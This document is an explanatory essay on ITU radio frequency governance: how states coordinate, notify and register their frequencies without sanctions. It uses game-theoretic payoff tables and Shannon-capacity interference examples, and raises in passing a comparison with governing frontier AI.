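# Why states follow ITU radio frequency rules without strong sanctions, and whether frontier AI has a comparable incentive

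## What the ITU asks of states and what it cannot do to them

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency where governments agree on how to share radio frequencies. Its radio rules are in a treaty, the Radio Regulations, which governs the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The Regulations date from 1906. Vallet (2024), in *Overview of Space Services and Regulatory Framework*, counted 40 conferences since then and more than 2,000 pages of text. Mobile phones, television, aircraft navigation and weather satellites depend on the Regulations.

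Radio needs rules across borders because a transmitter in one country can interfere with reception in another, and no law passed by the second country will reach the transmitter. A receiver picks up whatever energy reaches its antenna on its frequency. If two transmitters within range use that frequency, it picks up both, and the listener may get a poor signal, a wrong one or nothing at all. The ITU's *Radio Regulations* define interference as the effect of unwanted energy on reception. In *Harmful Interference / Infringement*, the ITU accepts that managing spectrum is a sovereign matter for each member, but notes that radio waves cross borders.

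The ITU's *Spectrum management*, a guide for national regulators, describes spectrum as non-depletable but limited. When a transmitter goes off the air, the frequency is as good as it was before, but only so many stations can share it at one place and time. A transmitter on a hill can cause interference in a neighbouring country. A satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above the same point on the equator, can reach about a third of the planet, so it can cause interference in dozens of countries.

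### Who acts

States make and revise the Radio Regulations at World Radiocommunication Conferences, which meet every three to four years. Each state has one vote. According to the ITU, members settle the general scope of an agenda four to six years ahead, and specialists from governments, industry and universities carry out technical studies in the meantime. The next conference meets in Shanghai in the autumn of 2027.

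The Radiocommunication Bureau (the Bureau), the ITU's radio staff in Geneva, does the daily work between conferences. It has an elected director, one department for space and another for stations on the ground, at sea and in the air. The Bureau examines governments' submissions and keeps the Master International Frequency Register (the Master Register), the ITU's database of recorded frequencies.

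The Radio Regulations Board (the Board) takes cases that the Bureau cannot resolve. Member states elect its twelve part-time members, who meet up to four times a year. The Board also approves the Rules of Procedure, the detailed instructions that the Bureau follows when it applies the treaty. Under the ITU Constitution, the organisation's basic treaty, Board members act as "custodians of an international public trust" and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own governments.

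Governments deal with all these bodies through their administrations. An administration is the department that acts for a state under the treaty, often a ministry or a telecommunications regulator. Only administrations file with the ITU. An operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the transmitter or satellite, needs an administration to license it and file on its behalf. Other governments can therefore write to the government responsible for any filing.

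### Bands, frequencies and interference

An *allocation* opens a band, a continuous range of frequencies, to a type of service such as broadcasting or aeronautical navigation. Conferences decide allocations and enter them in a table in Article 5 of the Radio Regulations. According to *Registration of Frequency Assignments in the ITU Master International Frequency Register (MIFR)* (2025), a report by South Asian regulators for the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), the table covers 8.3 kHz to 3,000 GHz and more than 40 services. An administration, not the ITU, later makes an *assignment*, which authorises one station to use one frequency under stated conditions, such as location and power.

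The table leaves governments a good deal of choice. It typically opens a band to several services, and each country picks the ones it wants on its own territory. Its neighbour may pick differently, and the services may not all be able to work in the same place. In some bands, conferences have limited this choice with a plan that reserves particular channels for particular countries (the treaty's term is *allotment*). In other bands, governments have to resolve conflicts as they arise, often station by station.

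The Radio Regulations allow some interference. Under No. 1.167, interference is permissible if it stays within agreed technical limits, and under No. 1.168, two or more administrations may accept a higher level among themselves, provided that this does not disadvantage other administrations. The treaty forbids *harmful* interference, which No. 1.169 defines in two parts. Interference with radionavigation and other safety services is harmful if it endangers their functioning. Interference with any other radio service is harmful only if it "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" the service and the service itself operates in accordance with the Radio Regulations, so a broadcaster who ignores the rules cannot use them to complain. The definition gives no figure in decibels, so two governments can look at the same measurements and disagree about whether the harm is serious.

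Under Article 45 of the Constitution, "all stations, whatever their purpose" must operate so as not to cause harmful interference to other members' radio services that keep to the Radio Regulations. The preamble to the Regulations repeats this sentence as No. 0.4. Article 6 of the Constitution requires each state to follow the rules in the stations it runs and to impose them on the operators it authorises, wherever a station engages in international services or could cause harmful interference abroad. Article 48 exempts military radio.

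### From a filing to the Master Register

An operator that wants to launch a communications satellite first goes to its administration, which sends the Bureau a technical description of the planned network. The Bureau examines this coordination request and publishes it so that other administrations can see whether their own networks might be affected. The states concerned then coordinate, a process that Jakhu, in *Dispute Resolution Under the ITU Agreements*, describes as merely a bilateral negotiation. The Bureau may make recommendations, but they are not binding. Once the administrations have agreed how to avoid interference between their networks, the one that filed the request notifies the Bureau of the frequency assignments it means to use. The Bureau publishes an acknowledgement and checks the assignments against the Radio Regulations. If the finding is favourable, it records them in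 the Master Register; if not, it normally returns them with its reasons. A recorded assignment has international recognition, which the ITU explains as meaning that other administrations must take it into account when they make their own assignments. The Bureau is supposed to deal with a coordination request within four months, but in 2025, when it received 206 of them, the average was 14.8 months, according to the ITU (2026). It needed another 2.7 months on average to acknowledge a notification for a space station and 6.9 to finish examining it. Meanwhile, the operator has seven years from submission to bring the network into use.

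Stations on the ground usually go through a shorter process. According to APT's report, an administration must notify the ITU of a frequency assignment if the station could cause harmful interference to another country's services, if it carries international traffic, or if the administration wants international recognition for it. Notice is also required in a few other cases, while some stations, such as those of radio amateurs, are not entered in the Master Register. A low-power mast deep inside a large country may never need an entry. For most terrestrial stations, the administration submits the notice in the three months before the station starts operating.

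Even so, the Master Register held 3.2 million terrestrial assignments in December 2024, according to the ITU's *Overview of terrestrial services* (2024). That was a quarter more than the ITU's 2016 figure of about 2,556,000. Neither figure includes satellites. In 2025 the Bureau processed 59,785 terrestrial notices, nearly a fifth more than it had expected. Governments can follow these changes because the Bureau publishes a circular of new notices and recorded assignments every two weeks. The circular has been running for more than 70 years, according to ITU News' *Keeping interference in check*.

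### No fines and no inspectors

Article 4 of the ITU Constitution makes the Radio Regulations binding on every member state, but the ITU can do little to a member that breaks them. It cannot fine a state, force an inspection of a transmitter site, or stop a transmission. Article 14 lists the duties of the Radio Regulations Board, and punishing members is not among them. The Board approves the Rules of Procedure, considers matters that those rules cannot resolve, and takes on further tasks that a conference or the ITU's governing Council gives it. A member can lose its vote for falling far enough behind on its dues, but not for jamming a neighbour's signals.

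National governments impose the penalties for breaking radio rules, and some are severe. The ITU's treaties bind only its member states, and only in their dealings with one another. An unlicensed broadcaster answers to its own government, which may be able to fine it or imprison its owner, depending on the country. States also own the monitoring stations that can detect such a broadcaster, and the ITU has to ask for their help to trace a signal.

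When harmful interference occurs, the ITU expects the two sides to deal with it. Their monitoring stations or operators may resolve it directly. If that fails, the administration concerned can ask the Bureau for help. In 2025 the Bureau handled 1,140 reports of harmful interference in its terrestrial work, compared with 3.2 million recorded assignments. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because one report may concern many stations, and the Bureau doesn't receive reports of interference that engineers resolve between themselves.

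The large number of filings does not prove that states obey the rules either. States want entries in the Master Register, and the Bureau can withhold them. It can return a notice, and it may cancel an entry if the administration does not confirm that the assignment is in use. So a government may file to protect its own stations, whatever it thinks of its duties to others. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it, because a transmitter works just as well without an entry.

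The ITU also lacks the wealth or power that might make states hesitate to defy it. Its members choose how much they contribute, within limits on how fast they may cut that amount. In the ITU's *Report to the thirty-third meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026), the Bureau's director described an effective freeze on recruitment that had left posts empty. The Bureau did not have enough staff to clear its backlog of coordination requests, although the backlog had been shrinking since May 2025. Administrations still send those requests, and satellite operators accept a wait of more than a year, even though the Bureau could not stop them from launching.

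Why, then, do most states and operators coordinate, notify and register their frequencies? The answer also matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the training runs that produce them), because no world authority can impose rules on the governments and companies developing it either. If states and operators follow the radio rules because they benefit from doing so, the next question is which tasks in governing frontier AI, if any, would also benefit those who comply.

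## What makes an agreement self-enforcing

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party does best by keeping it as long as the others do, with no outside body to punish a breach. In Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), each party compares what it would gain now by stopping with what it can expect to gain by continuing, and stops only if the immediate gain is larger. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such an agreement is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by departing from it alone. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit this view of equilibria to Robert Aumann's work from 1974.

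A self-enforcing arrangement can be bad for its parties. Two countries with ruinous tariffs against each other may be in an equilibrium if neither would benefit from cutting its own tariffs first. Self-enforcement also differs from what Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, calls harmony, where each party pursues its own interests and happens to do what suits the others, even without an agreement. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, suggests that harmony may explain why countries adopted a common calendar. Parties to a self-enforcing agreement need the agreement, because without it they could easily end up worse off.

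### Four games

Whether a party would gain by breaking an agreement depends on the payoffs. In the tables below, A chooses a row, B chooses a column, and each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

The simplest case is a pure coordination game. Two drivers are approaching each other on a narrow road.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
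| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two drivers have agreed to keep left, one who moves to the right reduces their own payoff from 2 to 0. Neither driver gains by breaking the agreement, and neither cares which side they agreed on.

Usually at least one party cares which standard is chosen. Suppose two railways meet at a border, one with narrow track and one with broad. Both want the tracks to match, but each would rather the other did the rebuilding. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes.

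| | B uses narrow track | B uses broad track |
|---|---|---|
| A uses narrow track | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses broad track | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both use narrow track, B gets 2 and would get only 1 by going back to broad, so it keeps the agreement even though it doesn't much like it. Reaching an agreement is harder. If each railway plays safe and sticks to its own track, both get 1, which is less than they would get under either agreement. The political scientist Stephen Krasner later analysed the radio spectrum as a game of this kind.

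Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that coordination rules, such as those for bank transfers between countries and for emergencies at sea, need no enforcement. But he adds that a state that has grown stronger might break the agreement to renegotiate it. In the railway example, B would lose 1 and A would lose 2 for every year that B held out with broad track. If A gave in, B would be better off by 1 every year from then on. The agreement is therefore less safe when a party thinks it can make the others switch than when it expects them not to.

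In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but the hare is the safe choice.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who leaves the stag for a hare drops from 4 to 3, so he gains nothing by breaking the agreement. But keeping it is risky. If A thinks B will turn up with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average, compared with 3 for the hare, so A should hunt stag only if p is at least three quarters. Doubt can therefore wreck an agreement that both hunters want to keep. Information about the other side's intentions can reduce that doubt, and Stein suggests that extradition treaties may provide this kind of assurance.

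The prisoner's dilemma is different. Two governments have agreed to keep their tariffs low, but each would like to export freely while protecting its own industries. (The payoffs are those of the politicians, who may profit from protection even if consumers lose by it.)

| | B keeps tariffs low | B raises tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps tariffs low | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A raises tariffs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

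Here A does gain by breaking the agreement. If B complies, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B cheats, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both raise their tariffs and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied.

Stein argues that these payoffs determine what sort of arrangement states need. Drivers and railways must *coordinate* to avoid an outcome that none of them wants, and a convention is enough because it is self-enforcing. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma must *collaborate*, with each giving up a choice that is better for it individually. This requires some way to watch for cheating and secure compliance, so Stein expects collaboration to produce more formal institutions.

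Some situations allow both agreements that are self-enforcing and agreements that aren't. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. An agreement that only A will swerve is self-enforcing, because A would rather lose face than crash. But if they agree that both will swerve, the agreement isn't self-enforcing, because each would do better by driving straight if the other swerves.

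In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) objected to political scientists' habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as *the* problem of international cooperation. Coordination problems behave differently, and a remedy for one kind of problem may be pointless for the other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that the scholars who drew this distinction still implied that problems like the prisoner's dilemma were more common and fundamental in world politics. They classed the choice of telecommunications standards as a coordination problem, which they considered the easier kind.

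### When repetition is enough

Governments usually deal with each other more than once, so one that raises its tariffs this year may face higher tariffs next year. The risk of retaliation can be enough to make both sides keep an agreement, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

A government receives a payoff of T (temptation) if it cheats a partner who complies, R (reward) if both comply and P (punishment) if both cheat. The weight it gives to the next round compared with this one is δ, a number between 0 and 1. This weight is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

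Suppose that each government keeps its tariffs low until the other raises them, and then keeps its own high for ever. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. A government that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A government that cheats gets T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

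δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the first-round gain from cheating. With the payoffs in the table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. When δ is one half, complying and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.3, complying is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

All this assumes that the victim notices cheating at once. If retaliation starts only after k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the same payoffs, δ must be at least 0.71 if retaliation takes two rounds and 0.87 if it takes five, so slow detection can undo an agreement even between quite patient governments.

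A short retaliation can be enough to deter cheating. If δ is 0.95, the cheat loses 1.9 from one round of retaliation, just less than the 2 it gained, and 3.7 from two rounds. But the more an agreement requires, the harder it is to enforce this way. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and have a δ of 0.95. Two rounds of punishment were enough to protect a treaty that cut tariffs by 5%. No treaty that cut them by more than about 37% could survive, even with endless punishment, because the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of the treaty.

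A high δ does not guarantee cooperation either. If each government expects the other always to cheat, each does best to cheat as well. And if both know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to comply in that round, so neither has a reason to comply in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Stein doubted that repetition would often work between states, because states can disappear, which leads them to see the game as finite, and because the stakes may be too high for any state to risk complying while the other cheats. This seems right for war but less obvious for tariffs, where a state can survive being cheated in one round.

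### Immediate harm, retaliation and outside penalties

In the strict sense of the term, which Stein uses, an agreement is self-enforcing only if breaching it immediately harms the party that does so, whatever the others do in response. A driver who swerves into oncoming traffic, for example, is hurt by the swerve itself. Nobody has to notice the breach, decide to punish it or have the power to do so.

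Under Telser's broader definition, an agreement is self-enforcing even if a party would gain at first by cheating, as long as the others' later response would turn that gain into a loss. The tariff agreement meets this definition whenever δ is high enough, but it doesn't meet Stein's.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also uses the wider sense, for treaties that no third party can enforce. In one of his two models, countries decide whether to sign, and the model determines the number of signatories and the terms of the treaty together. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that such a treaty can hold because its members cut pollution more when another country joins and less when one leaves, so a country that leaves loses some of the others' cuts. The treaty is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

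Barrett's other model is a repeated game in which threats must be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that after a breach, the other countries must still prefer carrying out the punishment to agreeing to drop it. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. This is partly because a violator benefits from the same cleaner air as everyone else and because, as Downs notes, each state has less incentive to punish violators as membership grows.

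Finally, a third party may make a breach expensive. From 1954 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. From 1978 new rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Owners fitted the tanks, although they were expensive and took up cargo space, and Downs and his co-authors quote a description of compliance as "almost perfect". The owners complied because port authorities could keep them out, so this isn't self-enforcement in either sense. The Bureau's power to refuse an entry in the Master Register is a milder sanction of the same kind.

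The three reasons often operate together, as when a driver on the wrong side of the road risks both a crash and a fine, but they fail in different circumstances. Retaliation works only if somebody detects the breach and is willing to act, and an outside penalty works only if somebody has power over the violator. Immediate harm deters violations without either condition, which makes it especially valuable between states. Barrett (2016), in slides on climate negotiations, called the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and asked why negotiators don't rely more on coordination.

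### What high compliance proves

States seem to keep most of their treaties with little enforcement. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains this without relying on payoffs in every instance. Recalculating costs and benefits takes time and staff, so officials tend to follow an established rule. A state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and years of negotiation may change how it sees those interests. Governments also feel some obligation to keep their word. When they do break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes argue, the cause is usually vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that change takes. For example, only about half the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had fully met its reporting requirement after four years. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help.

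Downs and his co-authors replied that high compliance may only show how little a treaty requires. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in a district that has cut orchestra rehearsals than in others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The important measure is therefore a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

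Downs and his colleagues found many agreements that required states to change little. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Where states agreed to deeper cooperation, as in world trade and European integration, they also strengthened enforcement. Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This fits the argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, but governments that care a great deal about a problem might ask for both strict rules and strict penalties, which would produce the same correlation.

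Chayes and Chayes had already answered part of this objection. They accepted that states may agree to less when they doubt that others will comply, but argued that a weak treaty can be a beginning. In 1985 the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set a 50% cut in consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by that date. Downs and his co-authors discounted the Protocol, citing research that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. But they conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. A treaty may therefore become easier to keep because the payoffs change while it is in force.

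Downs and his co-authors are right on the narrow point that a compliance rate can't show that enforcement is unnecessary. It also can't show that a treaty works. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

But the objection applies only to treaties that restrain something each state would like to go on doing, such as polluting or protecting its industries, and this limit matters for radio. A rule of the road may change behaviour a great deal, since drivers would otherwise choose sides at random, yet it leaves nobody with a reason to cheat. High compliance without enforcement is expected in such cases and does not show that the rule is trivial. Interpreting a compliance rate therefore requires knowing whether the parties would gain by cheating.

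### Four questions to put to any regime

Most real regimes mix several games, and their payoffs aren't given in advance. Four questions help to identify which games a regime involves, whether its rules concern radio, fisheries or the training of frontier AI.

*Does a breach hurt the party that commits it?* The harm has to come from the act itself and fall on whoever decides to commit it. If the risk is spread across the whole world, the violator may bear only a small share of the damage and keep all of the gain. Each kind of breach should be assessed separately, because crossing the centre line puts a driver in immediate danger and parking illegally does not.

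Whether an agreement enforces itself depends partly on how soon a violation does harm and who can see it. Harm that is ten years away does little to deter a government that faces an election in two. If the agreement depends on retaliation, visibility matters as much as speed, because the longer cheating goes undetected, the more patient governments must be for the agreement to hold.

An agreement can be self-enforcing if compliance earns a benefit that violators cannot get. Tanker owners, for example, bought new tanks because the certificate gave them access to ports. Such a benefit can work even when a breach does the violator no direct harm, but someone must be able to withhold it from violators, which is possible with a berth in a harbour but not with clean air.

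Hostility between the parties weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose each party, instead of caring only about its own payoff, also counts half of the other's payoff as a loss. The drivers still keep left, because doing so is now worth 1 to each of them and a collision is worth 0. In the tariff game, though, R falls from 3 to 1.5 and P from 1 to 0.5, while T stays at 5, so the δ needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If each side minds the other's gain as much as it values its own, no δ below 1 will sustain the tariff agreement, and the drivers no longer care whether they crash. If it minds the other's gain even more than that, a party may break the rule in order to harm the other, even at some harm to itself.

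## When interference hurts the one who causes it

A radio user who breaks the rules can lose by it, and a formula from communications engineering shows how much. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a channel can carry data without errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Doubling the bandwidth doubles the rate if S/N stays the same, but doubling the power of an already strong signal raises the rate much less, because power is inside the logarithm.

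### Two users and 36 MHz

Suppose that operators A and B both want the same 36 MHz, a common width for one channel on a communications satellite. The total noise across the band is 1 unit and each operator has 10 units of power, so an operator that spreads its power evenly over the band has a signal ten times the noise. Assume for now that each operator's signal also reaches the other's receivers at full strength, and that the receivers treat it as extra noise. *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands* (Etkin, Parekh and Tse, 2007) analyses a game of this kind for systems such as Wi-Fi that share a band without individual licences.

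If each keeps to its own half, it puts all 10 units into 18 MHz, where there is only half as much noise. The signal is now 20 times the noise, and each operator gets

18 × log₂(1 + 10/0.5) = 79 Mbit/s

If both use the whole band, each has twice the bandwidth but has to contend with the other's 10 units as well as the noise:

36 × log₂(1 + 10/(1 + 10)) = 34 Mbit/s

Now suppose that B keeps to its half and A spreads over the whole band, with 5 units in each half. A has its own half to itself but meets all of B's power in the other:

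18 × log₂(1 + 5/0.5) + 18 × log₂(1 + 5/(0.5 + 10)) = 62 + 10 = 72 Mbit/s

B receives 10 units of signal, 0.5 of noise and 5 of interference, so its rate is 18 × log₂(1 + 10/5.5), or 27 Mbit/s. The table lists A's rate first, then B's.

| | B keeps to its half | B uses the whole band |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its half | 79, 79 | 27, 72 |
| A uses the whole band | 72, 27 | 34, 34 |

A loses 7 Mbit/s by intruding, because it has moved half its power from a quiet part of the spectrum to a noisy one. B loses far more, 52 Mbit/s. A's loss also depends on its having a fixed amount of power. If A could add a second transmitter with another 10 units of power and use it in B's half, it would keep its 79 Mbit/s and gain about 17 more.

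This is a stag hunt. Neither operator gains by changing its choice alone, whether both keep to their halves or both use the whole band. An operator that retreated to its half while the other used the whole band would drop from 34 to 27. With these numbers, A should keep to its half only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same.

The operators therefore need a rule to reach the better outcome, though they may not need anyone to enforce it. The rule also has to say who gets which half, because if both move into the same one, each gets 17 Mbit/s, which is less than they would get with no rule. *Competitive Spectrum Management with Incomplete Information* (2010) likewise describes a split agreed in advance as a second equilibrium, better for both users than spreading out across the band. According to *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (2014), operators usually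 negotiate such an outcome through standards bodies.

Users gain more from splitting a band when their signals are stronger. In *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks*, Grokop and Tse (2008) calculate that when the signal is a thousand times as strong as the noise, two equally placed users can send about five times as much data in separate halves of a band as they can by sharing all of it. In the example above, they can send a little more than twice as much.

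Very strong interference can be harmless to users if their receivers can decode the unwanted signal and subtract it. Leshem and Zehavi (2009) note this surprising result in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*. But decoding other people's signals is complicated, and most practical systems separate users by frequency or time instead.

### How strong the interference has to be

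Distance, hills and antenna direction weaken the other operator's signal. The next table shows the rates, in Mbit/s, when each operator's signal reaches the other's receivers at less than full strength. In the last two columns, one operator intrudes while the other keeps to its half.

| Strength of the other's signal | Both keep to halves | Both use whole band | Intruder | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
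| Full | 79 | 34 | 72 | 27 |
| One quarter | 79 | 70 | 88 | 49 |
| One tenth | 79 | 93 | 100 | 62 |

When the interference is a quarter as strong as the wanted signal, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each operator gets a higher rate by intruding, whatever the other does, but if both intrude, each gets 70 Mbit/s instead of the 79 they would get by keeping to separate halves of the band. Etkin and colleagues use the same interference strength to show that this loss can grow without limit as both operators add power. If they share the whole 36 MHz band, neither can get more than about 84 Mbit/s, because the interference grows as fast as the signal, while in separate halves their rates keep rising with power.

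At one tenth, the operators do best by ignoring each other. Keohane calls this kind of situation harmony, and it is why two distant cities can use the same frequency without an agreement.

Splitting the band is therefore a coordination game only when interference is strong. If an operator can only choose between its half and the whole band, it gains by intruding once the other's signal arrives at less than half the strength of its own. An operator that can divide its power freely across the band gains by putting a little into the other half as soon as the other's signal arrives any weaker than its own, so the even split is only just stable when the two signals arrive at equal strength. Etkin and colleagues prove more generally that when two users each receive the other's signal more weakly than their own, the only equilibrium of a game played once is for both to use the whole band.

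Repetition can sustain the split, as it did the tariff agreement. With interference at one quarter strength, an intruder can get at most 89 Mbit/s for one round. If the other side then uses the whole band permanently, the intruder gets only 70 Mbit/s in each later round. Keeping to the halves is therefore worthwhile as long as δ, the weight given to the next round, is at least about 0.52.

### One-way interference

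Two operators rarely hurt each other equally. Suppose that A's signal still reaches B's receivers at full strength, but B's signal reaches A's at one tenth, perhaps because a hill shelters A's receivers. If A spreads over the whole band, it now meets only 1 unit of interference in B's half:

18 × log₂(1 + 5/0.5) + 18 × log₂(1 + 5/(0.5 + 1)) = 62 + 38 = 100 Mbit/s

A gains 21 by intruding. B still falls to 27, so it is harmed as much as before, but A no longer shares the harm.

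B can't deter A by retaliating either. If B spreads out too, A gets 36 × log₂(1 + 10/(1 + 1)), or 93, still more than the 79 it had under the agreement. Etkin and colleagues show that this limit is general. A user that spreads its power evenly always gets at least what it would get if everyone did so, so the other users can't make it accept less by threatening interference within their power limits.

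A different agreement could still hold. If A has 70% of the band and B has 30%, A gets 99 and B gets 55. Both prefer this to a free-for-all, in which they would get 93 and 34. Retaliation can protect this agreement if δ is at least about 0.54. But A gets the larger share only because interference hurts it less.

Unequal transmitter power has much the same effect. If both signals travel equally well but A has 10 units of power and B has 1, A gets 79 and B gets 29 in separate halves. If A intrudes, it again gets 100, and B gets 4. A weaker system can still do enough damage to enforce a fair division in one of Etkin and colleagues' examples, where the stronger system's receiver picks it up very clearly. In another, where both signals travel about equally well, it cannot. When the signal was ten times the noise, they found that selfish behaviour could reduce one system's rate by as much as half,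 but only in very lopsided situations.

Owning many stations can also make an operator more careful, because its own stations interfere with each other. Grokop and Tse modelled two networks in which links belonging to the same owner cooperate, and found that the denser network often voluntarily uses only part of the band. If signals fade with the cube of distance, the denser network starts to limit its use of the band once it has about twice as many links as the other. If they fade faster than the fourth power of distance, both networks may limit their use. The effect weakens as fading approaches the square of distance, the rate in empty space, so it should help satellite operators less.

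Mobile networks on either side of a national border are closer to the ITU's usual work. *Non-cooperative Behavior in Wireless Networks* finds that their operators have an incentive to adjust the power of the pilot signals that phones use to find a base station. When the model includes the cost of running those signals at high power, the operators face a situation that resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

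### Telescopes and mismatched satellites

A radio telescope only receives signals. If A shares the 36 MHz with a telescope instead of with B, it gets 79 Mbit/s from its own half and 36 × log₂(11), or 125 Mbit/s, from the whole band. A can therefore raise its rate by more than half by intruding, without losing anything. The astronomers have no signal with which to hurt A in return, however patient they are, so their protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the government that licenses A. Satellite navigation receivers can't retaliate either, which is part of why deliberately jamming them is attractive.

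Two satellite systems may both transmit but be built so differently that only one suffers interference. Suppose one operator sends a powerful signal to many small, cheap rooftop dishes, and its neighbour in orbit sends a faint signal to a few large ones. The powerful signal can disrupt reception at the large dishes, while the faint one may have no noticeable effect on the small ones. Large dishes are better at rejecting signals from the side, however, so the balance of harm depends on the details of both systems and would be equal only by coincidence.

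The mismatch is different between a geostationary satellite and a constellation of hundreds in low orbit, because interference can hurt both operators but one can avoid it more easily. Interference is worst when a low satellite lines up with the geostationary one, as seen from a dish on the ground. The constellation may be able to switch its customers to another satellite at that moment, whereas the geostationary operator usually has nowhere to move its own.

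Vulnerability to interference is more balanced between states than between individual operators. A government whose broadcaster drowns out a neighbour on one frequency may rely on that neighbour not to interfere with its aircraft or mobile phones on another. The neighbour can then respond on that second frequency, so interference that harms only one of two stations may lead to harm for both governments. This helps only if the governments are willing to link the two disputes, and it does little for a state with few stations of its own.

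### Noticing the harm and finding its source

Interference that hurts the intruder can deter it only if the intruder notices the harm. In the first example, A loses 8% of its rate. An engineer could easily blame bad weather or a faulty cable and leave the transmitter as it is. B loses two thirds of its rate and will certainly look for the cause, but A is the one that has to change its behaviour.

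Delay also weakens retaliation, as it did with tariffs. In the prisoner's dilemma at one quarter strength, the δ that operators need rises from 0.52 to 0.88 if B takes five rounds to respond. B also has to know whom to blame, since spreading its signal over the whole band hurts every other user there, including those who kept the agreement. The culprit is obvious when the band has two users, but may not be when it has fifty or when one of them is a satellite that passes overhead in minutes.

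Compliance is easier to check under some rules than others. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* recommends separate bands partly because it is much easier to check which frequencies an operator is using than to measure exactly how much power it is putting into each. If operators split a band, a signal in the wrong half is enough to show a violation, while an agreement to share the band at reduced power requires careful measurements, which the parties may dispute.

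Users may also exaggerate the interference they suffer to try to get a larger share, since a fair division depends on how strongly each receiver picks up each transmitter. Etkin and colleagues propose several checks. For example, if a user reports that its receiver picks up a transmitter well, the transmitter can send a test message that the receiver could decode only if the report were true. Other users can also compare the reported strengths with the stations' positions, because a set of false reports may not match any possible arrangement of stations.

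### Who gets the larger share

So far the even split has been the obvious agreement, but stronger interference makes many others possible. Suppose that each operator's signal reaches the other's receivers at twice the strength of the intended signal. Any division that gives each operator between one third and two thirds of the band is then stable. An operator with two thirds gets 96 Mbit/s and one with a third gets 59. Their total is almost as high as under an even split, and neither would gain by intruding, though each would prefer to have the larger share.

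Krasner argued in 1991 that this is the real problem in the politics of communications. States are already on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no state can gain unless another loses, and they are fighting over where on it to settle. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger explain the argument in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (1996) using the battle of the sexes, the game of the two railways. Nobody gains by cheating in that game, so states have less need of an institution to catch cheats than theories based on the prisoner's dilemma suggest. The outcome depends on which state can impose its preferred rule.

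Krasner described three ways a powerful state can get the agreement it prefers. It can decide who takes part in the negotiations, set the rules, including who moves first, or change the other side's payoffs with threats or promises. Moving first is especially useful in radio. If one state believes another has irrevocably committed itself to using two thirds of a band, its best option is to take the rest. The ITU's practice of favouring the earlier filing, known as date priority, is one way to decide who moves first. A state can also bargain harder if it needs the agreement less.

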